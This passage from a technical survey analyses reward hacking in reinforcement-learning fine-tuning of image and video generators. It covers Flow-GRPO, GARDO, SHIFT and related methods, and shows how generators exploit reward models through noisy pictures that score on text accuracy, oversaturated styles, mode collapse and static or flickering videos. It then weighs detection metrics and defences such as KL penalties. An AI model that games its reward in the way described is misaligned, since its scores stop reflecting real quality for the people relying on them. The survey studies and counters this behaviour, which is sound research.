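A first test of which steps affect each reward needs no training. TempFlow-GRPO measured how much PickScore varies when only one denoising step is random. Samples made this way could also be scored for text accuracy, aesthetics and motion. The comparison should use raw scores, because normalisation would hide the differences.

The training experiment should then compare three schedules. The first weights text alignment and visual quality equally throughout. The second gives text alignment 75% of the weight in the first half of denoising and 25% in the second half, and the third reverses those figures. All three schedules give each reward the same total weight, and each step the same total weight. The experiment should normalise the advantages separately for each reward and rescale them to the same overall size at each step, so that no schedule gets larger updates.

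The training method for the video model LingBot-Video, described in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), is a suitable starting point for a test. It makes one denoising step random per group and normalises each reward separately, so only the reward weights would have to change with the step. The test would use several seeds and held-out human ratings. If the hypothesis is right, emphasising text alignment at early steps should beat the constant mix, and the reversed schedule should do worse. If both schedules beat the constant mix, the benefit comes from varying the rewards rather than from matching them to the right steps.

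## How do image and video generators exploit their rewards?

Better credit assignment and better-balanced rewards make a generator's scores rise faster, but this is useful only if its pictures improve too. Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises without the improvement it is meant to measure, or at the expense of quality or diversity. In an early example, the DDPO model produced pure noise when it was rewarded for large files.

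He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a formal definition. Let $\tilde R$ be the measured reward, $R$ the true one, and $J(\pi, R)$ the average of $R$ over the pictures that generator $\pi$ makes. The measured reward is hackable if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad\text{for some}\quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \tilde R),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. In other words, at least one generator with the highest possible score makes worse pictures than the original. The text-accuracy reward (OCR) is hackable in this sense, because a correctly spelled sign in front of grey static gets full marks. The definition doesn't cover lost diversity, though. $R$ judges one picture at a time, so a generator that draws the same excellent portrait every time has an excellent average.

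### How researchers detect it

Nobody can compute the true reward, so researchers look for signs that it has fallen. Most often they check held-out metrics, which are scorers that played no part in training. To test Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues scored pictures generated from DrawBench, a varied set of prompts, with four such models: the LAION aesthetic predictor, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Human comparisons can catch faults that no scorer measures, but they are slow and usually done only once, after training.

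Diversity has to be measured separately. He and colleagues use a pretrained vision network to turn each picture in a group into a list of numbers, then average the distances between all pairs. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivGenBench, which tests whether a generator can still produce variety on request, using 3,200 prompts that ask for particular faces, art styles, layouts and photographic tones. A model could pass that test and still draw nearly the same picture each time it gets the same prompt, which only the pairwise distances would reveal.

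Looking at the pictures remains essential, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can design a metric for it.

### One generator, several rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards and tracked eight metrics. Janus-Pro generates an image as a sequence of tokens instead of denoising it, so the results are more informative about reward models than about diffusion training.

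The team tried one preference reward, HPS, and two rewards that measure how well an image matches its prompt. GDino uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, and ORM is a fine-tuned image-and-text model that judges whether the image matches the prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with GDino. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but the metrics of the smaller model trained on HPS began to collapse after about 1,200.

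Each reward mostly improved its own kind of metric. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for composition and agreement with the prompt. Training on GDino or ORM did the reverse. PickScore, VQAScore (another measure of agreement with the prompt) and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward.

Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colors. Training on GDino or ORM produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle, which suit a detector but are less varied and less realistic. All four runs also produced distorted objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

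To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible artefacts, and checked which picture each reward model scored higher. They counted ties as half.

| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION aesthetics | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
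| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |

GDino and ORM usually fail to distinguish the flawed picture from the other one, and HPS does little better than chance. The aesthetic predictor scores the flawed picture higher more than half the time.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the generator exploits this blind spot, but their benchmark results support only the weaker claim that training fails to remove artefacts. The table shows realism, which GPT-4o judged on the WISE benchmark, and faithfulness, EvalAlign's automatic score for how well a picture's content matches reality.

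| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Faithfulness, 1B | Faithfulness, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.764 | 0.869 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.757 | 0.854 |
| GDino | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.783 | 0.896 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 | 0.756 | 0.861 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.784 | 0.896 |

Faithfulness hardly changed, and the smaller model became more realistic under every reward. The clearest case of hacking is the larger model trained on HPS. Its aesthetic rating on WISE rose from 0.553 to 0.653, while its realism fell and its consistency with the prompt dropped from 0.434 to 0.416.

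### Legible text in a ruined picture

He and colleagues found a starker case when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the OCR reward for 600 steps without a KL penalty. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but HPSv3, a held-out preference score, fell from 9.70 to 8.11, the diversity measure from 21.8 to 18.2, and GenEval from 0.63 to 0.52. The signs were readable, but the pictures were noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

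Part of the cause is that the reward depends only on the letters. That alone would let the background drift at random. But the same network draws both the letters and the background, so an update that sharpens the letters also changes the rest of the picture, and without a penalty nothing corrects those changes.

Training on GenEval for 2,000 steps did similar damage. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, while HPSv3 fell to 6.73 and diversity to 15.6. The CLIP score rose from 28.2 to 28.4, so a researcher who checked only that metric would have missed the problem.

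### The same style for every prompt

Chen and colleagues use the term preference mode collapse for when a generator loses diversity by converging on a few high-scoring kinds of picture. They trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1, alone and together with CLIP, and tested it on DivGenBench. Higher scores mean more variety on three of the benchmark's four measures, but for faces a lower score does.

| Method | Training rewards | Faces | Art styles | Layout | Tone |
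|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS-v2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPS-v2.1 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS-v2.1, CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPS-v2.1, CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |

When HPS-v2.1 was the only reward, fine-tuning FLUX with Flow-GRPO removed three quarters of its coverage of art styles. Models trained with either Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO drew nearly identical faces for prompts that asked for different people, and did not produce black-and-white or dark pictures when asked. The usual quality metrics barely changed. ImageReward went from 1.67 to 1.66 with DanceGRPO and to 1.70 with Flow-GRPO.

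Chen and colleagues attribute reward exploitation to biases in the reward model. In one example, the prompt asked for a minimalist picture, but the generator made an oily, over-rendered one that received a high score from the reward model HPS-v2.1. When they added the word "realistic" to the prompt given to the reward model, glossy pictures like this scored lower. This is good evidence that the reward model favours gloss, which explains why the generator produces this style.

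It doesn't fully explain why other styles disappear. GARDO gives the best possible distribution of pictures for one prompt under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$:

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta} .$$

Suppose the original model draws glossy and matte pictures equally often, and the scorer rates glossy ones 0.02 higher. The trained model should then draw glossy pictures $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often as matte ones at $\beta = 0.01$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 0.002$. (GRPO divides rewards by their spread, so its $\beta$ is on a different scale.) This would happen even if people really did prefer gloss by that small margin. The training objective causes the collapse, because maximising an average score never rewards keeping a second style, and the scorer's bias determines which style remains.

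Chen and colleagues' remedy, which corrects the score, preserved variety. But SRPO, a baseline that uses the same technique to recover clean images for scoring, also produced more varied faces, styles and layouts than FLUX without fine-tuning. SRPO's HPS-v2.1 score was lower than FLUX's (0.296 against 0.310). Variety may therefore depend as much on how strongly a method optimizes the score as on the score's bias.

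Some denoising steps also matter more than others. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) used DDPO to train a generator of celebrity faces on the LAION aesthetic score. The average score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, and the new faces clustered around the original model's highest-scoring face. They then generated pictures using the trained model for the first, noisiest steps and the original model for the rest. The noisiest steps had the largest effect on the result, and the researchers attribute the collapse to over-optimising them. The test is better evidence of where the collapse happens than of why, because a face's overall structure can hardly change after those steps.

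### Videos that freeze or flicker

In video, a generator can also exploit how a reward measures motion. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, describe a simple case. If an object moves without changing brightness, the following quantity should be zero at every pixel:

$$\delta = \frac{\partial I}{\partial f} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla I .$$

Here $I$ is brightness, $f$ is time within the video, $\mathbf{u}$ is the estimated velocity of whatever the pixel shows, and $\nabla I$ is the change in brightness across the frame. Ye and colleagues found that minimising $\delta^2$ to encourage coherent motion produced blurry, static videos. Both terms in the formula are zero in a frozen video, and blur shrinks both. Real videos score worse because lighting changes and camera sensors add noise.

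A video with little motion isn't proof of reward hacking, however. Ye and colleagues observe a widespread loss of motion after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward.

The opposite fault is spurious motion. Li and colleagues warn that if training emphasises motion too early or too strongly, the generator may produce rapid flicker or camera shake, which raises the motion score but makes the video worse. The score evidently rises with some kinds of change that aren't real movement. Li and colleagues show example videos of the problem but don't measure how often it occurs.

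They do measure a bias in VideoAlign. They sorted 2,000 real videos by subject and compared scores between subjects, assuming that visual quality should be about the same across them. VideoAlign's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean, apparently in per cent) was as high as 55.8, compared with 3.4 for the larger model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The bias was even stronger on generated videos. A low figure can also mean that a scorer rates everything alike, so this doesn't prove that the larger model judges better. In GRPO, all videos in a group share a prompt, so a generator can exploit the bias only by drifting toward subjects that aren't in the prompt.

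Sampling can contribute as well, as when HunyuanVideo exploited its reward in DanceGRPO's tests because the samples for a prompt started from different noise.

### How much hacking did Flow-GRPO produce?

Liu et al. state that Flow-GRPO led to very little reward hacking. He et al., using the same generator and OCR reward, present Flow-GRPO as a method that ruins pictures, but the two teams' numbers are compatible.

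| Test | Text accuracy | Aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO's own tests, before training | 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Same, with KL penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| Same, without KL penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| GARDO's tests, before training | 0.58 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 22.40 |
| Same, without KL penalty | 0.93 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 21.82 |

Both teams saw similar losses without the penalty. For example, PickScore fell by 0.55 in one test and 0.58 in the other. The claim of very little hacking refers to the version with the penalty, so the penalty explains most of the disagreement.

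The kind of damage depends on the reward. Without the penalty, training on GenEval lowered Liu and colleagues' DeQA score from 4.07 to 2.77. Training on PickScore raised it to 4.16 and improved the other quality metrics too, probably because they measure much the same thing as PickScore. But the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. With the penalty, Liu and colleagues saw no such collapse, though they judged this by eye and reported no diversity score. Chen and colleagues did measure a large loss of variety with Flow-GRPO, but they used a different generator and a different reward, so the two findings don't conflict.

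Longer training can also make hacking worse. Even with their own remedy, He and colleagues found that HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.6 to 21.0 between 600 and 1,400 steps, while text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96. But Flow-GRPO's runs with the penalty did less damage than those without it, even though they took longer.

A larger doubt concerns the metrics Liu and colleagues used to check for hacking: the aesthetic predictor, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. On Hong and colleagues' pairs, these models picked the clean picture 42%, 51%, 68% and 65% of the time, respectively. DeQA does respond to some kinds of damage, as its fall to 2.77 shows, but stable scores on these metrics are weak evidence that a generator draws no extra limbs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge occasional hacking on certain prompts.

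### Do more rewards help?

A second reward can remove the incentive for a particular exploit. Training the larger Janus-Pro model on HPS and GDino together gave better realism, consistency and aesthetics on WISE than training on either reward alone. The consistency score was 0.478 with both, against 0.416 with HPS and 0.445 with GDino. Hong and colleagues call the protection partial because the pictures were still oversaturated and full of artefacts.

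In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding CLIP as a training reward restored much of the variety in faces, layout and tone. But it also slowed the rise in HPS-v2.1, which ended at 0.333 instead of 0.361 with DanceGRPO and at 0.343 instead of 0.367 with Flow-GRPO. Some of the restored variety may therefore come from optimising HPS-v2.1 less. With DanceGRPO, the coverage of art styles got worse, and the CLIP score was lower with the CLIP reward (0.286) than without it (0.293).

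A weakness of adding rewards together is that a gain on one can offset a loss on another. He and colleagues compared their method with training on 0.8 × OCR + 0.1 × aesthetics + 0.1 × ImageReward. Suppose this sum uses the raw scores. For their model that hacked the OCR reward, the gain of 0.35 in text accuracy adds 0.28, while the losses of 0.40 in aesthetics and 0.22 in ImageReward subtract only 0.06, so the hacked model scores well above the original. Training on this sum might still find a better compromise, but the two quality rewards have too little weight to rule out the hacked one. He and colleagues report only that text accuracy rose more slowly with the sum.

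Adding a reward can make a model's output worse. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Wan2.1 with DanceGRPO, using all three VideoAlign scores as rewards lowered its visual quality. With only two rewards, visual quality rose from 3.448 to 3.493.

Larger weights would not help with faults that none of the rewards detect. Many image rewards are built on CLIP. HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of it fine-tuned on human preferences, and the LAION predictor uses its features. In video, a single network produces all three of VideoAlign's scores. Hong and colleagues also tested the reward mix of an earlier method, T2I-R1, which combines HPS and GDino with ORM and a model that answers questions about pictures. Compared with HPS and GDino alone, the four rewards lowered faithfulness by 0.015 in the smaller model and raised it by 0.010 in the larger one.

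## Which measures limit reward hacking, and what do they cost?

The simplest defence against reward hacking is to stop training before the images deteriorate. Black and colleagues did this with DDPO by picking the last version of each model before its images got worse. Stopping early gives up whatever the model could still have learned, and someone has to notice the damage first. Later methods try to make longer training safe, but each is worth using only if it does better than stopping early.

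### The KL penalty

The most common measure is the KL penalty in the GRPO objective. For one denoising step it can be written as

$$D_n = \tfrac12\, w(t_n)^2\, \|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2 ,$$

where $w(t)$ is the same factor that sets the size of each step's gradient. With Flow-GRPO's sampler, $w(t)$ grows ninefold as $t$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the same change in velocity costs 81 times as much near the end. The penalty therefore guards texture much more strictly than composition. That suits the noisy backgrounds that come from training on text accuracy, but it is probably less help against a model that gives every picture the same layout.

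For trajectories drawn by the current generator, the penalties of all steps add up to the divergence between the two models' distributions of whole trajectories. This divergence is never smaller than the one between their distributions of finished pictures, because different trajectories can end in the same picture. The penalties may therefore include changes that are not visible in the finished pictures.

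A weak original model also limits what training can achieve. *GARDO*, by He and colleagues, gives a formula for the best penalised generator. Under this formula, training can change the odds between two pictures only by a factor that depends on their difference in reward. Suppose the original model draws four wolves correctly once in 100 tries and otherwise draws three, which earns 0.75 instead of 1. Training can then multiply the odds of success by $e^{0.25/\beta}$. The best generator succeeds 11% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ on the scale of raw rewards and 60% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$, and more training can't improve on these figures.

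To measure the drawback, He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw one to nine objects, then asked it for ten or eleven. Each trained model in the table had 2,000 training steps.

| Training | Accuracy on trained counts | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.04$ | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
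| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Because the number of steps is fixed, the table doesn't show whether the penalty lowers the final accuracy or only delays it. Other results suggest that the penalty mostly delays it. Flow-GRPO reached similar rewards with and without the penalty. When He and colleagues trained with DiffusionNFT, the model with the penalty scored 0.72 on GenEval after 400 steps and 0.90 after 1,200, while the model without it scored 0.94 after 400.

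### Penalising only suspicious pictures

GARDO tries to avoid the delay by applying the penalty only to pictures whose reward looks untrustworthy. Let $w(\cdot)$ now stand for the share of the batch that a picture beats on some score. GARDO computes

$$\mathcal{U}(x) = w(\tilde R(x)) - \tfrac12\big[\,w(\hat R_1(x)) + w(\hat R_2(x))\,\big],$$

where $\tilde R$ is the training reward and the other two scores are the LAION aesthetic score and ImageReward. A sign that beats 90% of the batch on lettering but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward gets 0.65. The penalty applies to roughly the top 10% of pictures.

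GARDO also updates the reference model, replacing it with the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold, and after 100 updates at the latest. A run of 2,000 updates therefore has about 20 or more resets. The penalty limits how fast the generator moves, but not its total distance from the original model.

A third component rewards diversity. For each picture in a group, GARDO uses features from the vision network DINOv3 to find the distance $d_i$ to the most similar other picture, and multiplies the picture's advantage by $d_i$ if the advantage is positive. Near-duplicates therefore earn little credit, and bad pictures gain nothing by being unusual. The GARDO paper describes this as amplifying the advantage of diverse pictures. As written, though, the formula mostly shrinks positive advantages, because the average distance between pictures in the paper's tests is only about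 0.2. Unless the code rescales these advantages, the model then learns mainly from bad pictures.

Leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation also helped a little. With text accuracy as the reward and no penalty, this raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32. The penalised runs below leave out the division too. Plain KL uses $\beta = 0.01$ for every picture, and GARDO uses $\beta = 0.04$ for the pictures it flags.

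| Reward and method | Training reward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Text, plain KL | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text, GARDO without diversity term | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
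| GenEval, plain KL | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval, GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reaches the same training reward as an unpenalised run with much less damage. Some damage remains, since HPSv3 after training on GenEval is still below the untrained model's score. Plain KL does better on both held-out scores, but it had also reached a lower training reward by then. The comparison is fairer in the DiffusionNFT runs, where GARDO scored 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3 after 400 steps, while plain KL scored 0.90 and 10.04 after 1,200. Diversity fell by about a third in both runs.

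The diversity scores favor GARDO because the method trains on distances between DINOv3 features and the test measures those same distances. GARDO scores 25.0, which is 25% above the version without the diversity term but only 14% above the untrained model. DiverseGRPO, another method that rewards diversity, has a reported gain of 13% to 18%, but these percentages are hard to compare because the baselines and measures differ.

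The extra scorers add little computation for images, but the defects they miss are a bigger problem. Both often gave the flawed image the higher score in Hong and colleagues' pairs, so GARDO's gate will often miss a malformed hand. The GARDO paper leaves open whether the method is practical for video.

### Clipping and leftover noise

Clipping is supposed to limit each update, but *GRPO-Guard* found that importance ratios in flow models drift below 1, so clipping no longer restrains updates as intended. The formula for the ratio explains the drift. If an update shifts the mean of a step by $\Delta$, and the sampler had drawn the noise $z$ with spread $\eta$, then

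$$\log\rho = \frac{z\cdot\Delta}{\eta} - \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2\eta^2}.$$

For noise unrelated to the shift, the first term averages to zero, while the second is always negative. Suppose an encoded picture has 65,536 entries, the program averages $\log\rho$ over them, and the update shifts every entry's mean by 2% of $\eta$. The ratios then centre on 0.9998 with a standard deviation of about 0.00008. With a clip range of 0.0001, the upper limit is nearly four standard deviations above the centre, so clipping hardly ever stops an update toward a high-reward picture. Most low-reward pictures have ratios below the lower limit and no longer contribute to the update.

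GRPO-Guard normalises the ratios so that they centre on 1 at every step, which requires no extra images. It also evens out the gradients across steps, a more doubtful change given Lee and Ye's test on FLUX.

The sampler can also mislead the reward model. In the last of ten equal steps, from $t = 0.1$ to 0, Flow-GRPO's formula adds fresh noise of about 0.074 and overcorrects for the old noise by 0.027. Even with a perfect network, the finished encoding contains noise of about 0.08, where the schedule specifies none. The generator may then increase its reward by compensating for noise that ODE sampling never produces. Much like Savani and colleagues' sampler, Flow-CPS removes the excess by adjusting the mixing weights so that the total noise always matches the schedule. This correction requires no extra network evaluations, but it leaves the last step without noise, so the policy gradient can't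 train that step.

### Real data as the anchor

The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the pictures the trained model generates. It heavily penalizes pictures the reference model would rarely generate, but only lightly penalizes abandoning a style. Suppose the reference model draws glossy and matte pictures equally often, and the trained model draws a matte one once in a million times. The reverse divergence is 0.69. The forward divergence, which averages over the reference model's pictures instead, is 6.2, and it keeps growing as matte pictures become rarer.

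With real data as the reference, minimising forward KL amounts to raising the likelihood of that data, which the ordinary denoising loss does approximately. Data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL) uses forward KL in this way. So does SHIFT, the video method that Ye and colleagues developed to improve motion. If $\ell_\theta(x)$ is the ordinary denoising loss on a video $x$, SHIFT minimises

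$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[A(y)\,\ell_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(x)\big],$$

where $y$ is a generated video with advantage $A(y)$ and $x$ is a real one. Ye and colleagues derive this from forward KL, but their derivation gives every generated video a positive weight, while advantages can be negative. The derivation therefore motivates the loss without establishing it.

An anchor's value depends on how it affects the quality in question. Ye and colleagues assume that real videos have perfect motion, yet ordinary fine-tuning on those videos lowered Stable Video Diffusion's motion score from 4.39 to 2.69. The data term protects appearance but worsens motion, so any improvement in motion has to come from the reward.

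### A reward that changes with the generator

SHIFT's reward comes from two networks trained to tell real videos from generated ones. One looks at how brightness changes between frames compared with the estimated movement, and the other follows randomly chosen points through the whole video. An ideal classifier of this kind outputs

$$r(x) = \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)} .$$

During fine-tuning, SHIFT keeps training the classifiers on the generator's newest videos, so an exploit earns less reward as it becomes more common. If flicker at first occurs in 1% of both real and generated videos, it doesn't affect the reward. If the generator then starts to flicker in 30% of its videos, the retrained classifier gives flicker a reward of $\log(0.01/0.30) = -3.4$. The generator receives a score from the classifier but no gradient, which avoids one source of instability in adversarial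 training.

The ablation on Stable Video Diffusion shows the effect of each part. Higher scores are better except for the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which measures how far generated videos are from real ones. "Shared noise level" means that the real and generated videos in an update receive the same amount of noise.

| Version | Appearance | Motion (VBench) | Motion score | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
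| Untrained | 83.68 | 85.89 | 4.39 | 396 |
| Frame-to-frame reward only | 81.62 | 91.01 | 4.29 | 503 |
| + shared noise level | 82.53 | 87.18 | 3.75 | 472 |
| + shared noise level, retrained reward | 83.06 | 87.28 | 3.75 | 451 |
| + shared noise level, long-term reward | 82.48 | 89.31 | 4.14 | 460 |
| All parts | 83.63 | 86.98 | 4.35 | 402 |

Retraining the reward reduces the damage from reward hacking. With the long-term reward in place, retraining raised appearance by 1.15 points and cut FVD by 58, but it lowered VBench motion by 2.33 points. The full version scores close to the model before fine-tuning on nearly every measure, so retraining may protect the model partly by changing it less.

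In the main comparison, SHIFT scores 84.69 overall on VBench, Flow-GRPO 84.63 and the untrained model 84.41, so the two methods are practically tied. SHIFT's main advantage is speed, since each epoch takes 2.46 times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 19.35 times for Flow-GRPO. However, it needs real videos and classifiers suited to the targeted quality.

### A detector for artefacts

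Hong and colleagues address the blind spot they found by adding a separate reward for pictures without artefacts. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general image-and-text model, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure improves the question by testing a wording on about 200 labelled pictures, having a language model examine the mistakes and propose new wordings, and keeping the best. The resulting detector scored the clean picture higher in 161 of their 202 pairs (80%), compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best existing model.

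The table shows WISE benchmark scores for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, trained with and without the detector. Before training, the model scored 0.547 for realism, 0.553 for aesthetics and 0.434 for consistency with the prompt.

| Other rewards | Realism | Aesthetics | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 | 0.416 → 0.426 |
| GDino | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 | 0.445 → 0.447 |
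| ORM | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 | 0.442 → 0.467 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 | 0.478 → 0.478 |
| T2I-R1's four rewards | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 | 0.466 → 0.495 |

Realism rose in every case, most of all with HPS, which had done the most harm. Aesthetics usually fell, partly because the pictures were less saturated. GPT-4o, the judge, may favor some of the same features as the detector, and the gain may differ in size between Janus-Pro and diffusion models. The detector requires one pass of a 7-billion-parameter model per picture. Because nobody retrains it during fine-tuning, a generator could eventually learn to exploit the fifth of cases it gets wrong.

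### Comparing pictures and smoothing scores

Pref-GRPO, described earlier, replaces scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons. He and colleagues object to the amount of computation this requires. Comparing every pair in a group of 24 pictures takes 276 judgements, while scoring each picture takes only 24, and the method needs a reward model that can compare pictures. Dropping the standard deviation adds no computation and works with any reward, though its effect in their tests was small.

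Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, start from the idea that some high scores resemble adversarial examples, where a tiny change to a picture raises its score without improving it. They replace the reward with its lowest value within a small distance $\varrho$ of the picture:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|\le \varrho} r(x+\delta) \approx r(x) - \varrho\,\|\nabla_x r(x)\| .$$

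Suppose one picture scores 0.30 where the reward has a slope of 1, and another scores 0.31 where the slope is 4. With $\varrho = 0.01$, their smoothed rewards are 0.29 and 0.27, so the first picture now ranks higher. Kim and Sim also shift the generator's parameters in the direction that lowers the reward, and compute the update at the shifted parameters.

Evidence for this idea comes from training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, where the reward's sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. The measurements were taken at different points in training, so any two quantities that drifted steadily over that time would also be correlated.

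The training results are better evidence. Smoothing was added to several techniques that backpropagate through the reward model. With one of them, AlignProp, it raised HPSv2.1 from 24.9 to 32.0, PickScore from 20.2 to 21.5 and ImageReward from 0.03 to 0.53. With ReFL, a stronger baseline, it raised ImageReward from 0.79 to 0.90 and PickScore from 21.96 to 22.13. The training reward also rose, so smoothing seems to improve optimisation in general, not only to restrict the generator. The gains were much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3.

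Perturbing the parameters requires a second gradient, which roughly doubles the computation per update. The method also requires a differentiable reward, and Kim and Sim leave combining it with policy gradients to future work.

### Weighting by confidence in the reward

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Trust*, weight each prompt by how far its average reward $\bar R$ exceeds an expected level $R_{\text{prior}}$:

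$$w = 1 + \alpha\big[\,2\,\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(k(\bar R - R_{\text{prior}})\big) - 1\,\big].$$

Bayesian prior-guided optimisation (BPGO) treats a high reward as a sign of reliability, which is risky as a defence against reward hacking because an exploited reward is also high. The expected reward comes from the original model's videos for text-to-video and is a running average for images. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights lie between 0.5 and 1.5.

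BPGO also adds a second GRPO loss with transformed rewards, which jump upward when the original reward reaches the expected level. If that level is 0.25, rewards of 0.249 and 0.251 become about 0 and 1.3. The transformation therefore increases the difference from 0.002 to about 1.3, although BPGO's developers say that it compresses ambiguous differences.

They trained FLUX on HPSv2 and tested each part separately:

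| Training | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2398 | 0.2270 | 1.148 |
| GRPO | 0.2564 | 0.2242 | 1.061 |
| Prompt weights only | 0.2578 | 0.2244 | 1.079 |
| Transformed rewards only | 0.2562 | 0.2273 | 1.238 |
| Both | 0.2434 | 0.2288 | 1.214 |

The weights meant to represent confidence barely improved the held-out scores. The transformation improved them much more, though the stated theory doesn't explain why. Combining the two reduced the gain on the training reward by 78% compared with GRPO.

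On text-to-video, with a different reward, VideoAlign's overall score was 0.09 before training, −0.54 after GRPO and −0.05 after BPGO, so BPGO prevented most of the loss but did not improve the score. The image-to-video comparison is less useful because even the reward used for training fell under the GRPO baseline, from 2.67 to 2.07. BPGO adds little computation because it reuses the same samples and scores.

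### Which measures beat stopping early?

A measure that lowers the training reward will usually reduce hacking too, but so would a shorter run. Results are more informative when held-out scores improve while the training reward holds up. This is true of GARDO compared with unpenalised GRPO, of Kim and Sim's smoothing compared with the methods it extends, and of BPGO's transformation on images. It isn't true of the full BPGO, and SHIFT's retrained reward is hard to judge because the versions weren't compared at equal motion.

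Little of this evidence comes from human judges. Kim and Sim had 17 people compare pictures, but they call the study too small for firm conclusions. Hong and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and He and colleagues rely on automatic scores for the results above, and some of those scores come from the same families of models that provide the rewards.

In the studies covered here, each of the newer methods has been tested only by its own developers. The KL penalty has the broadest support. Flow-GRPO and GARDO both found that it protects held-out scores, even though GARDO's developers had reason to emphasise its faults. But Xue and colleagues found that it made little difference in DanceGRPO, so its value depends on the generator, the reward and the length of training.
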